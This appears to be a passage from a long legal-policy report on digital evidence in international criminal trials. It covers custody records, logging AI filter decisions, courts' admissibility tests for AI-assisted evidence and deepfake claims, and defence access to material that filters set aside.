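The danger to evidence is narrower than that example suggests, because an attacker normally has to create both files together. Changing somebody else's video while keeping its MD5 hash is much harder. But OTPLink, the prosecutor's submission website, accepts files from anonymous senders. A sender could prepare two versions of a video with the same MD5 hash, submit one and publish the other during the trial. The prosecution would then have to explain why a different video had the same hash as its exhibit. Recording a SHA-256 hash alongside the MD5 one would prevent this with almost no extra work.

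### Three places to start the record

The phone app eyeWitness to Atrocities starts the record when someone presses the button to film. The International Bar Association launched it in 2015 with help from LexisNexis, which hosts the database. IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes* explains that the app records the phone's GPS position and movement, the date and time, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, then adds a hash. RELX's launch statement, *EyeWitness to Atrocities App launched*, also describes a custody record embedded in the file. After the user uploads a recording, nobody can alter it, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*.

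Faking all these signals consistently is harder than writing a false caption. But someone could point the phone at actors, or at a screen playing a fake video, and the app would add genuine coordinates and a valid hash. So the bar association overstates what the app can do when it says, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *IBA-backed app helps document war crimes* (2021), that the app can answer questions about location, date, time and authenticity with certainty. The app is also closed-source, as the directory entry *eyeWitness to Atrocities* notes, so outside experts can't read the code to check how it seals a file.

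Some of the app's features protect users but can weaken the evidence. Users can disguise its icon and quickly delete a recording or the whole app. This could save someone's life at a checkpoint, but deletion may destroy the only copy. They can submit footage anonymously, but then a court may have no one to question about it. They also decide what to upload, which is clearly the right rule for people in danger, but leaves the archive with no record of what they held back.

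The main limitation is that few people have the app open when something happens. Its users had contributed 100,000 items by October 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone*. That is about 9,000 a year. Mnemonic, which copies public posts, archived more than 500,000 videos in the eight weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Quick, or about 9,000 a day. (Quick writes that Mnemonic also verified them, but at that pace this can't mean the kind of checking that located the Ghanfuda executions.)

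An archive like Mnemonic's can collect so much more because the witness doesn't have to prepare anything, but it usually has little information about a file's history before the download. Quick notes that X, Facebook and Telegram routinely remove the data that would identify the device, place and time of recording. The archive can show that a file was at a particular address on a particular day, which is valuable if the platform later deletes the post, but it usually can't show who filmed the video or how many people edited it before it appeared there.

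The record in the ICC prosecutor's eVault starts later still, when the prosecutor's office receives the material. The office introduced this cloud-based store in August 2023 to replace a vault on its own premises. eVault keeps electronic evidence permanently, with backups, information about each item's context and "a full audit trail". The trail can help show whether anyone inside the office altered a file, but it can't fill gaps in the record that came with the file.

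A cloud vault also makes the court depend on its suppliers. The office built the eVault in a project with Microsoft and other companies, and the United States has since imposed sanctions on the court's elected officials. *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions* (ICC) confirms that sanctions now also apply to the court as an institution. In *US sanctions*, Anderson (2026) interviews the scholar Benjamin Thorne about how the court is dealing with the need to move away from American technology. If the office moved its evidence again, it could compare hashes from before and after the move to show that the files were intact. It would also have to move the audit trail, which could be harder if the log only makes sense inside the supplier's software.

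### Recovering provenance years later

Archives often receive material with a poor custody record or none, and someone must find out where it came from. The UN's mechanism for Syria, the IIIM, treats this as a separate task. In 2025 it paused work on a case file about chemical and conventional attacks in 2017 because, to go further, it needed government archives and witnesses inside Syria, as well as more material from the international chemical weapons inspectors. It decided its staff would be more useful on other work, including obtaining provenance information for evidence it already held, so that prosecutors could make better use of that evidence in criminal cases.

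Reconstructing the chain of custody for a hard drive full of videos might mean tracing the activist who handed it over, asking who filmed and copied each video, and looking for earlier copies to compare. Recording the same details at the handover would have taken minutes. Ten years later, the activist may have died, moved or forgotten, and any new statement depends on memory. A hash computed then can only be used to detect changes made to the files afterwards.

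IIIM doesn't report how many items lack provenance or how often its staff recover it. It reports processing 96 "properties" in 2025, but a property is a batch that can be anything from the record of one interview to an entire hard drive, so the number gives little idea of how many files staff had to document.

By 31 January 2026, IIIM had received 544 requests for assistance from 17 jurisdictions, 107 of them in the previous twelve months. The requests concerned 362 investigations and prosecutions, and IIIM had assisted with 259. Meanwhile, its proposed budget for 2026 was 14.5% below the level approved for 2025, and 12 posts were due to be cut.

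The shortage of money also affects what prosecutors receive. IIIM says it has had to limit the scope of searches in its repository. A prosecutor who receives ten videos after a limited search can't tell whether an eleventh exists, unless the reply explains which parts of the repository IIIM searched and how. The date of the search matters too, because the repository keeps growing. The same query may find nothing in March and an important document in September, so IIIM repeats some searches periodically.

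### Recording what the filter did

A custody record can account for everyone who handled a video after its selection without explaining why anyone selected it. Suppose a filter passes on items that score at least 0.50, and in March it gives the Telegram video 0.48. Nobody opens it. In September the archive installs a newer model, which scores the video at 0.61, and a reviewer recognises it as evidence. The archive's manager now wants to know what else the March search missed, and why. That requires a log of the search itself:

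| What to log | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Which items were in the collection at the time | Whether the search could have found the video at all |
| Model version and settings | Whether a change of software explains the new result |
| Exact query or prompt, and its language | What the investigator was looking for |
| Score of every item, including discards | How close the discarded items came to selection |
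| Cutoff, and who chose it | Whether a slightly lower one would have included the video |
| Which items people opened, and where they stopped | Whether a person ever saw the video |
| What reviewers saw on screen, decided and later changed | Whether the software or a person rejected it |

When an archive finds that an item was wrongly rejected, it needs to know whether software or a person rejected it before it can fix the problem. In the opioid lawsuits, Cormack and Grossman could trace most of the older process's misses to the human reviewers only because they had separate records of the software's decisions and the reviewers' decisions. An archive that logged only the final selection might spend money replacing software that worked well.

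The archive should save the scores when it runs the search, because it may not be able to reproduce them later from the logged settings. A company may withdraw the model, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Saving the scores takes little storage. An identifier and a score for each of a million items would fit in less than 100 megabytes. One score for every second of the 4,400 hours of Rio body-camera footage would be about 16 million numbers, or about 60 megabytes.

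The more serious drawback of selection logs is the risk to confidentiality. A list of queries could reveal whom investigators suspect and which towns their witnesses come from. The ICC suffered a cyberattack in September 2023, so a leak is a realistic concern. The logs need at least as much protection as the evidence, and an archive may have to withhold parts of them from outsiders.

Logging also matters outside criminal cases. IIIM has developed software that matches details from different sources in its repository to help find missing people. If the software finds no match, a family has good reason to ask which records it compared and whether someone should search again with another spelling of the name.

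### What existing standards require

The ICC's 2023 protocol has detailed fields for each item, including the hash of an electronic file and a list, in date order, of everyone who had custody of the item. For translations, it also records who produced them and whether they are drafts. But it has no field for a model, query, cutoff, score or reviewer's decision. Adding these fields would solve only part of the problem, because the protocol covers items that a party provides to the court. Discarded material normally never gets that far, so a useful selection log has to cover the whole search.

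Other technical standards deal mainly with different stages. ISO/IEC 27037 covers the identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence, which UNODC's *Standards and best practices for digital forensics* describes as only the initial handling. A filter that runs on the stored collection comes later. CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence*, a European specification for evidence of chemical, biological, nuclear and similar incidents, sets out custody data and audit logs, but its published summary doesn't mention how the evidence was selected. The *Leiden Guidelines* on digital evidence in international courts leave technical standards to the ICC's protocol. The Berkeley Protocol is more promising because filtering, like translation, could reasonably count under it as processing that investigators should document.

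Quick's proposal would considerably strengthen the rules on custody. For each item, investigators would log the source device, the time, the tools they used, their own identity and a SHA-256 hash. The court would also distinguish originals from edited, converted and platform-compressed copies. Poor documentation would reduce the weight of the evidence but wouldn't make it inadmissible, so that victims who film on an ordinary phone aren't excluded. The ICC's protocol does have fields for hashes and custody chains, contrary to Quick's claim. The criticism still has some force, because a list of people who held a file doesn't show what they did to it.

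Quick wants a second investigator to be able to repeat the steps that established where and when a video was filmed, and to reach the same conclusion. The same principle could apply to the search that found the video, but the investigator would also need the filter's scores and cutoffs and the review decisions, which Quick's list leaves out.

Duterte's lawyers raised the question of filtering in September 2026, before his trial for crimes against humanity. The prosecution wanted to add a field to the protocol for the web address of online evidence. According to Millenas (2026), *Duterte camp asks ICC to tighten verification of digital evidence*, the defence objected that an address doesn't show how investigators discovered an item or "whether AI tools were used to filter the evidence". The defence asked for another field to show whether an expert report accompanied each item. The reports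 would cover the item's source, custody, metadata and verification, and the expert's qualifications and methods. As Millenas describes them, they would not specifically have to explain any filtering, even though the defence had raised that concern.

The prosecution called a blanket requirement for expert reports unreasonable and unnecessary, according to VERA Files' *ICC prosecution opposes Duterte defense bid to require expert reports*. Millenas (2026), in *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence*, reports that the judges refused the request on 28 September, partly because so many reports could needlessly delay the trial. Under the judges' existing directions, the defence first identifies a problem with a particular item, and the prosecution then decides whether the item needs supporting material such as an expert report. However, the judges approved the field for web addresses. It will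 show where an item was online when someone captured it, but not which search led them there or what else that search returned.

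## When courts admit digital evidence that software helped to find

How much the Duterte defence's question about filtering matters depends on what the prosecution is trying to prove. If the prosecution plays the resident's Telegram video to prove that shells hit the town, the video can be sound evidence even if the filter that found it is unreliable. If it offers a face match to prove that the accused was there, a mistake by the software could lead the court to a wrong finding.

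### What the software contributed

A party can use software to locate an item, to alter it, or to draw a conclusion from it. The court needs different information in each case:

| What the software did | Example | What the court needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Located an original item | A munitions filter ranked a Telegram video highly | Whether the video is genuine, and where and when someone filmed it |
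| Altered an item | A program sharpened a blurred badge | What changed, and whether the original supports what the new version shows |
| Produced a conclusion | A program matched a face to a name | How often the program is wrong on material like this |

A court usually doesn't need proof of a filter's accuracy to accept an item the filter helped to find. In the million-item example, about 85% of the review pile was irrelevant, but that doesn't matter for a particular video once an analyst has watched it, matched its skyline and found the crater on a satellite image. Similarly, when police find a knife because of an anonymous tip, the knife's value as evidence doesn't depend on how often the caller is right.

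Altered items are harder to assess because alterations vary so much. Brightening a picture applies one simple operation to all of it, and another expert can repeat it from the original. AI enhancement is riskier because a model trained on other pictures may fill in detail that the camera never recorded. If a badge is ten pixels wide in the original and the enhanced version shows a clear eagle, the eagle may have come from the training pictures. In 2024, a judge in Washington State refused to let a murder defendant show jurors an AI-enhanced phone video, partly because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method.

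When software produces a conclusion, its error rate matters directly. Suppose a program compares one face from a video with a database of 100,000 others and wrongly matches two people once in a million comparisons, the invented figures from the INTERPOL example. If the man in the video isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

So "one in a million" is a misleading way to describe the risk. The value of a match also depends on how likely the man was to be in the database. If the chance was 50% and the program recognises 90% of the people who are there, about 82% of its matches will be correct. If the chance was 10%, only about 33% will be. If blurred phone footage makes false matches ten times as common, the figure in the first case falls from 82% to 31%. A judge who knows none of these numbers has little basis for deciding how much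 weight to give the match.

Labels, transcripts and translations are also conclusions, though less obviously. A prosecutor who plays an original recording with machine-made subtitles is offering both the recording and an interpretation of what people said in it.

A party that uses located items to show a pattern also needs to prove that the filter was accurate. Suppose an archive holds videos of 100 strikes on hospitals and 100 on military positions. The filter was trained mostly on hospital footage, so it passes on 90 of the hospital strikes and 30 of the others. Even if analysts verify all 120 videos correctly, 75% of the strikes will appear to have hit hospitals, when the true figure is 50%. That difference could matter a great deal to a charge that an army systematically attacked civilians, and checking the individual videos would not reveal it. The filter's accuracy also needs proof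 when a party claims that an archive contains no video of something, such as rebels firing from the hospital, because the filter may have missed it.

### The ICC's test

The ICC applies Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, when deciding whether to consider evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Digitalize It* (2023) describes a three-step test. Judges first ask whether an item appears relevant. They then assess its probative value, meaning how much it could help to prove something, which depends on its reliability, credibility and authenticity. Finally, they consider whether using it would prejudice the accused's right to a fair trial.

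The Telegram video would be relevant if the shelling were part of the charges. It would have probative value if investigators could establish the place and date and had good reason to think it genuine. It might be prejudicial if, for example, the prosecution relied on an anonymous speaker in the recording whom the defence could never question. The filter's score has no obvious place in any of these steps. The reliability of a face match, however, is part of its probative value, and the judges could ask for error rates, though Article 69(4) doesn't require them to.

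In practice, ICC trial judges often accept an item into the record when a party submits it, and assess its relevance, probative value and possible prejudice only when they write their judgment. The court's Appeals Chamber approved this approach in 2018, in the witness-bribery case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and his associates. Judges must still rule early on some objections, such as a claim that investigators obtained the evidence by violating someone's rights.

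Judges have good reasons to wait before ruling on exhibits. A video of an empty road may look irrelevant until a witness testifies, months later, that the accused's convoy used it. Early rulings also take time. If judges spent ten minutes in court on each of 5,000 exhibits, they would need about 140 six-hour days. The ICC also has no jury to protect from unreliable material, and its professional judges can disregard it.

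The burden falls mainly on the defence. Its lawyers may not learn which exhibits mattered until they read the judgment, so they have to challenge all the doubtful ones or guess. Errors may also be harder to spot. If the judges give a face match slightly too much weight alongside forty other exhibits, even a careful reader of the judgment may not notice.

### The Al-Werfalli warrants

The ICC's 2017 warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli is the usual example of a court relying on videos from social media. According to *ICC issues arrest warrant for Libyan strongman ally*, the warrant covered 33 killings in seven rounds of executions, and his own troops had filmed and posted several of the videos. The videos show him shooting prisoners in the head or ordering others to shoot them.

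As well as the videos, the ICC (2017) based its findings on witness interviews, internal orders, posts by the media centre of his unit, the Al-Saiqa Brigade, and reports by international organisations, campaign groups and research centres. The witnesses and internal orders could support what the videos showed, and the unit's own posts made it harder to argue that his enemies had invented everything.

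One of the judges' findings depended on an absence of evidence. DW reported that they saw no information showing that a legitimate court had tried the victims. This mattered because Werfalli had presented at least one of the killings as carrying out an order, and executing a prisoner after a proper trial is not the same crime as executing one without a trial. The finding was reasonable, since a real trial would probably have left some trace in the orders or the witnesses' accounts. Still, it relied on the prosecution's search in a way that the videos did not, because the judges would have seen the same evidence if investigators had missed a record of a trial.

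The warrant is only limited evidence of how judges would have treated the videos at trial. Judges can order an arrest if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone committed a crime, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt they need for a conviction, and they decide on the prosecutor's application without hearing from the suspect. The ICC (2018) issued a second warrant the following July, but Werfalli died in 2021 without appearing in court, so no defence lawyer cross-examined anyone about the videos.

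The Lieber Institute cites the ICC's 2019 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda as an example of judges using other documents or testimony to confirm digital evidence. It also describes the court using information within a file, such as its location data, and experts who can explain its metadata. Because platforms often remove metadata from uploaded videos, outside confirmation is likely to matter most for material in atrocity archives.

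Corroborating evidence is less convincing if the same search produced all of it. Investigators who use a filter to look for videos of tanks in a town can expect to find some, including videos from other years and other towns that have the wrong captions. Verification should remove those. If ten videos remain, they may support the claim that an army was there, but investigators can't tell from those ten how typical they are of the thousands nobody opened. A witness who has never seen the videos, or a satellite image from a company that took no part in the search, is a more independent check.

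### Claims that a video is fake

The defence can also argue that a video is fake, but judges have fairly consistently asked for a specific reason to believe it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court considered claims that someone had manipulated footage from police body cameras. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claims because nothing supported them. Under the council's guidance, judges similarly shouldn't accept that a recording is synthetic just because the technology exists, but they also shouldn't dismiss the possibility without considering it.

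In two American cases, courts rejected unsupported suggestions that digital evidence was fake. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a decision to stop a defendant from demonstrating how easy it is to fake a text message, because he hadn't connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021, a New York court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Both cases appear in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US federal rules of evidence.

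Furman's committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), which it is keeping in reserve. It has two stages:

1. The party that calls an item fake has to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI.
2. If that party succeeds, the other side has to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than courts normally apply to authenticity.

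At the second stage, having a witness identify the square would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake could fool someone who knows the square well.

The draft protects genuine evidence from vague accusations, but its requirements are hard for a defendant with little money to meet. Finding signs of fabrication may take a forensic expert and the original file, and a converted copy from a platform may no longer contain those signs. The Duterte judges' approach, in which the defence first identifies a problem with a particular item, creates a similar difficulty.

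The committee has held the rule back because it has found few real examples. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed (1.6%) had dealt with a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. This low rate is weaker support for waiting than it seems, because the survey counted challenges and would have missed any fake that nobody questioned. Judging a filter only by the items it selects for review has the same weakness, since it misses any relevant items the filter left out.

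For war crimes, the best source on these claims is the TRUE project, led by Yvonne McDermott Rees at Swansea University. It studies trust in "user-generated evidence", meaning recordings that people make on their own devices. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that the project has been building a database of national and international cases involving such evidence. When the article appeared, the researchers had not yet seen anyone in mass atrocity proceedings use the "liar's dividend", the advantage a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss real footage as fake. They thought this might change as deepfakes of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza spread.

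Governments have dismissed real videos as fake outside court, as with those from Mahibere Dego and Cameroon. The tactic may be less tempting in court, where a lawyer has to explain why the satellite images and witness testimony match the supposedly fake video. In *How courts deal with deepfakes and AI?* (2026), an episode of the podcast Asymmetrical Haircuts, McDermott Rees says that judges face increasingly complex challenges with visual evidence but that manipulation has "always been around".

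TRUE also staged a mock jury trial in September 2023, with the former ICC judge Howard Morrison presiding. The case was fictional, but its central exhibit was a real video from Twitter, which Bellingcat had verified. According to 9BR Chambers, the prosecution said the video showed a second airstrike hitting while rescuers were trying to free someone from rubble. The defence, which didn't need to prove that the video was fake, questioned how far jurors could rely on an online post when nobody was sure who had filmed it and so nobody could call that person as a witness.

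This is a good test because it resembles the problem archives have. An analyst can establish where the camera stood without knowing who held it. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes* describes the researchers' plan to show a recorded trial to mock jurors and analyse the language of their deliberations. This can reveal reasoning that a verdict doesn't show, such as whether a juror trusts the video itself or only Bellingcat's reputation. But a single trial can't show how often jurors would reach the wrong answer, and professional judges may reason differently.

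The project has therefore also studied ICC judges. *New Evidence, New Challenges* (McDermott Rees, Hausknecht and Liefgreen) examines their views on user-generated evidence and on judging in an age of AI. McDermott Rees (2025) has also written a guide that explains common open-source techniques to judges and other fact-finders. Such training should help them follow an argument about shadows or skylines, but it can't give them the error rate of a face-matching program that nobody has tested.

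### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion, the requirement covers the AI too. But it does not apply when no expert testifies. Furman gives the example of a witness who offers the result of a face search but only "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

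The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The original version applied the reliability requirements for experts to any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. According to the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the committee's parent body reviewed the proposal in June 2025. It went out for public comment that August.

A few commenters on the proposed rule thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her wording would have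 suited atrocity archives well, since it covers a face match but not an original video. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert, but Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover products of "artificial intelligence". A party offering AI output without an expert witness at trial would have to show that it:

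- will help the judge or jury decide the facts;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

To have a court admit digital evidence that software helped to find, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

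The committee's draft explanatory note is more useful to an archive than the rule itself, because it lists what a judge would normally examine. If a prosecutor relied on a classifier's output, without a weapons expert, to prove that a video shows a cluster munition, the judge would consider whether the training pictures were representative and whether anyone had validated the classifier in circumstances similar enough to the case. A good score on clean renderings would not show that the classifier had been validated for shaky footage from Aleppo. The judge would also look at what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and how much the defence knows about how it works. A selection log would almost completely answer the question about records.

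Some AI systems produce results that nobody can explain. The note says that courts should usually find such a system unreliable. Under its approach, though, a court could still find the system reliable if an expert described how the developers trained it and used validation studies to show that it makes few errors.

The revised rule would not normally apply to an original video that a filter had found. The committee's definition of AI includes filters, since it covers systems that make "recommendations", but the filter did not produce the video. If the prosecution presented the filter's count of hospital strikes as evidence of a pattern, the rule could apply, because a human statistician who offered the same count would probably have to qualify as an expert.

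No American court can apply Rule 707 yet, and perhaps none ever will. In May 2026 the committee decided not to release the revised version for comment until technology experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs Rules 707 and 901(c), according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario may move faster. Its draft civil rules cover AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and their text was due in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated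 evidence* (2026).

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead close the gap with hearsay law, which generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reports that he would extend the definition of hearsay to what an AI system "told" a witness, then use the existing framework to separate good AI evidence from bad. Furman's committee thinks hearsay law fits poorly because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would also do little at the ICC, which has no general ban on hearsay.

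### Can judges weigh what nobody has measured?

There are serious arguments for the ICC's flexibility. A fixed rule written for one generation of software could be out of date before anyone applied it. A strict validation requirement could harm victims by excluding useful evidence from a small archive that can't afford a large test. Judges who hear a whole case can also compare the software's output with everything else they know.

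That comparison can let a court reach a fairly strong conclusion from a weak software match. Suppose the face match has a 47% chance of being correct, as before, and phone records then place the suspect near the scene. If such records are twenty times as likely when he is the man in the video as when he isn't, the odds that the match is correct rise from about 0.9:1 to 18:1, which is a probability of about 95%.

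But this calculation starts from the 47%, which came from a known false-match rate, a known recall and a database of known size. If the real starting figure were 8%, the same phone records would raise it only to about 64%. Judges don't have to use formulas, but they make the same kind of estimate when they decide how much a match adds. Without validation, they may be guessing at the starting point, and a display that makes the match look certain could influence the guess.

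The supporting evidence also has to be independent of the match. If investigators show a witness the suspect's photograph because the software selected him, the witness may identify him only because he resembles the man in the video. This error would be easy to make, since software is especially good at finding people who look alike.

In its 2025 *Position Paper* on a draft policy from the prosecutor's office, the ICC Bar Association's AI working group asks for stricter safeguards. The group supports using machine learning to organise large collections such as intercepted calls and satellite images, but it calls "black box" algorithms "incompatible with judicial accountability". It asks the office to adopt protocols for the forensic review of AI outputs and for disclosing the "algorithms behind evidence selection". It also wants defence teams to have technical training and equal access to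 tools and experts.

The working group goes further than the draft American Rule 707 would, because it wants transparency about how the prosecution selected evidence as well as about the conclusions software produced. This is sensible for claims about patterns, but the group's emphasis on explaining the algorithm is less convincing. A judge might have a complete description of a neural network, running to billions of numbers, and still not know how often it mistakes one man for another. A test on a few thousand faces from similar footage would measure that error rate. Rule 707 comes closer to the right priority because it would let good validation make up for a missing explanation.

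Error rates can't fully replace explanations of what a program relied on. A program might be right 99% of the time overall but fail whenever a soldier wears a particular kind of scarf. If the accused's case depends on footage of a man in that scarf, the overall rate is of little help to him. An explanation might expose the problem, although testing the program on footage of men in such scarves would be more direct.

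The question remains open at the ICC. In March 2026, the court hosted a conference on the subject of AI. The programme, the European Society of International Law's *Artificial Intelligence and International Criminal Justice* (2026), listed keynote speeches by two ICC judges, including one titled "To Predict or To Judge". Other speakers were to discuss "'AI-Proofing' ICC Procedure", the right to challenge what nobody can explain, and reforms to the court's legal framework. Marta Bo, a scheduled commentator, also wrote *Artificial Intelligence in the Prosecution of International Crimes* (2026), an article due in *International Law Studies*.

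The ICC could require validation without a new rule of admissibility. Judges could keep accepting videos that software located, as they do now, and ask for error rates only when a party relies on a conclusion from the software or on a pattern in what it found. For a face match, the test should use footage of similar quality and a database of similar size to those in the case. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 comparisons without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. For a pattern, the court would need the filter's recall for each type of incident, because an overall figure could not have revealed the problem in the hospital example.

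## The defence's access to material the filter set aside

Some of the videos that nobody has opened may help the accused, but judges can't weigh them. Suppose a commander is on trial for shelling the town in the Telegram video, and investigators looked for evidence with a filter that detects explosions and munitions. A clip of his unit crossing a river 80 kilometres away that afternoon could clear him, but the filter would rank it near the bottom because it shows no explosions. It would do the same with a recording in which the main witness tells a neighbour that he never saw who fired.

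As with other rare evidence, a filter can have high recall and still miss most of this *exculpatory* material, meaning items that tend to clear the accused or reduce his guilt. In the million-item example, suppose 200 of the 10,000 relevant items are exculpatory. If the filter passes on only 40 of them but 8,960 of the other 9,800 relevant items, its overall recall is 90%, yet 160 exculpatory items are among the discards.

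Retraining the filter would only partly help, because what counts as exculpatory depends on what the defence argues. The river clip becomes important if the commander says he was with that unit, and investigators may not learn that he will say so until shortly before the trial.

### What the Rome Statute requires

Article 54(1)(a) of the Rome Statute requires the ICC prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Article 67(2) also requires the prosecutor to disclose to the defence, as soon as practicable, evidence in the prosecutor's possession or control that he or she believes tends to show innocence, reduces guilt or may affect the credibility of the prosecution's evidence. In cases of doubt, the court decides.

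Read literally, Article 67(2) doesn't cover the discards, because nobody can have the belief it requires about a video they haven't opened. Article 54(1)(a) is more useful because it governs the investigation itself, including the searches. If investigators run forty searches for evidence of guilt and none for evidence of innocence, they have hardly investigated the two equally, even if they disclose every exculpatory item they see. To meet the duty, they would have to look just as seriously for alibis, attacks by other armed groups, orders to hold fire and statements that contradict their main witnesses.

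The phrase "possession or control" leaves another gap in disclosure. If a UN mechanism searches its millions of items and sends the prosecutor fifty, the rest stay with the mechanism. The prosecutor may have no duty to disclose them, but should ask the mechanism to search for exonerating material as well.

The prosecutor's published plans concentrate on efficiency. McIntyre and Vialle, in *The Use of AI at the ICC*, quote the office's aim of filtering out irrelevant material so that staff can focus on "the most probative and relevant information". Whether this filtering helps or harms the accused depends on what the office tells the software to treat as relevant.

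The most detailed rulings on such searches come from the European Court of Human Rights. They don't bind the ICC, but its judges must apply the Rome Statute consistently with internationally recognised human rights.

### The Icelandic bank emails

Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, collapsed in October 2008. Weeks earlier it had announced that a member of Qatar's royal family had bought 5% of its shares, and investigators later found that the bank had lent the entire purchase price. Icelandic courts convicted three of the bank's leaders and a major investor, and the Supreme Court sentenced them to prison terms of four to five and a half years.

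The four men complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019). The prosecutor had used an e-discovery program called Clearwell to run keyword searches on the data his office had seized. Investigators then narrowed the results with more searches and by reading documents. The defence had much less access to the earlier stages than to the later ones:

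| Material | Size | Access for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the prosecutor held | About 20 million emails, plus other data | Their own emails and recorded calls |
| Results of the first Clearwell searches | 775,802 documents in three folders | No general access |
| Documents that investigators considered relevant | Not reported | Could consult them, with a list |
| Evidence in court | About 6,300 pages | Copies of nearly everything |

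The defence asked for a list of the material the prosecution hadn't submitted or, failing that, a list of documents in the three folders that matched 15 search terms. The trial court refused because no such lists existed and the police had no duty to create them. The government later argued that a list of the emails alone would fill 400,000 pages and that giving the defence access would expose the private affairs of bank customers and employees.

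The European judges treated the full collection and the search results differently. They accepted that prosecutors with a vast amount of unprocessed data may sift it, though they said the defence should in principle have a chance to help define what is relevant. But the four men hadn't identified any issue that more searches of the full collection might clarify, and the judges were reluctant to approve a "fishing expedition". They reasoned that the prosecution didn't know what was in the unread data either, so it had no advantage over the defence.

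The judges were more critical about the 775,802 documents, because the prosecution had reviewed and selected from them without involving the defence or a judge. Further searches seemed technically straightforward, and the judges saw no insurmountable privacy problem. Refusing to let the defence search these documents, or have someone do so on its behalf, would in principle raise an issue under the right to adequate facilities for preparing a defence.

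Even so, the court found by six votes to one that the lack of access had not violated the right to a fair trial. The defendants had complained often, but they had never formally asked a judge to order access to the full collection or new searches, and they hadn't specified what kind of evidence they wanted. (The court did find a violation on another ground, because the son of one of the Supreme Court judges had worked for the bank.)

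Judge Darian Pavli, who dissented on access, called it "rather far-fetched" to say that the prosecution had no advantage. His criticism is convincing because, although neither side had read the remaining emails, the prosecution had already searched them for what it wanted. A search for signs of guilt removes incriminating documents from the unread pile and leaves most of the exculpatory ones behind.

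Pavli also compared the demand for specific requests to asking for the exact location of a needle in a haystack. The comparison goes a little too far, since a defendant can often name an issue, such as who approved a loan, without knowing which email would settle it. But these defendants had offered 15 search terms, so the majority's complaint that they hadn't been specific enough seems harsh.

### Fourteen million files in *Rook*

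Seven weeks later, the same court ruled in *Rook v. Germany* (2019), where the authorities had agreed to give the defence access to everything. Michael Rook, a former managing director of a large electronics retailer, argued that his lawyer had too little time and inadequate means to examine it.

Police investigating Rook for bribery had recorded about 45,000 phone calls and copied 14 million files from devices they seized at his home and elsewhere. They added transcripts of 28 calls and printouts of about 1,100 files to the case file, or roughly one call in 1,600 and one file in 12,700.

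Rook's lawyer could listen to the calls at a police station for up to four hours each weekday, with an officer present. At first he gave the police search criteria, and they copied the matching recordings to a laptop for him. He later received lists of calls as well, and the authorities put a laptop with all the recordings in the prison where Rook was held. The lawyer examined the recordings 22 times in about a year. If he had used all four hours each time and the calls had averaged three minutes, he could have heard about 1,760 of them, or 4%.

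The files were harder to use. Police had loaded them into a forensic program that cost €4,031.72, and the copy the lawyer collected in May 2012 opened only in that program. The German trial court refused to pay for it, noting that Rook could afford three lawyers. In September the lawyer received a version that free software could open. The trial court gave its judgment 108 days later, so the defence would have had to open about 130,000 files a day to read them all.

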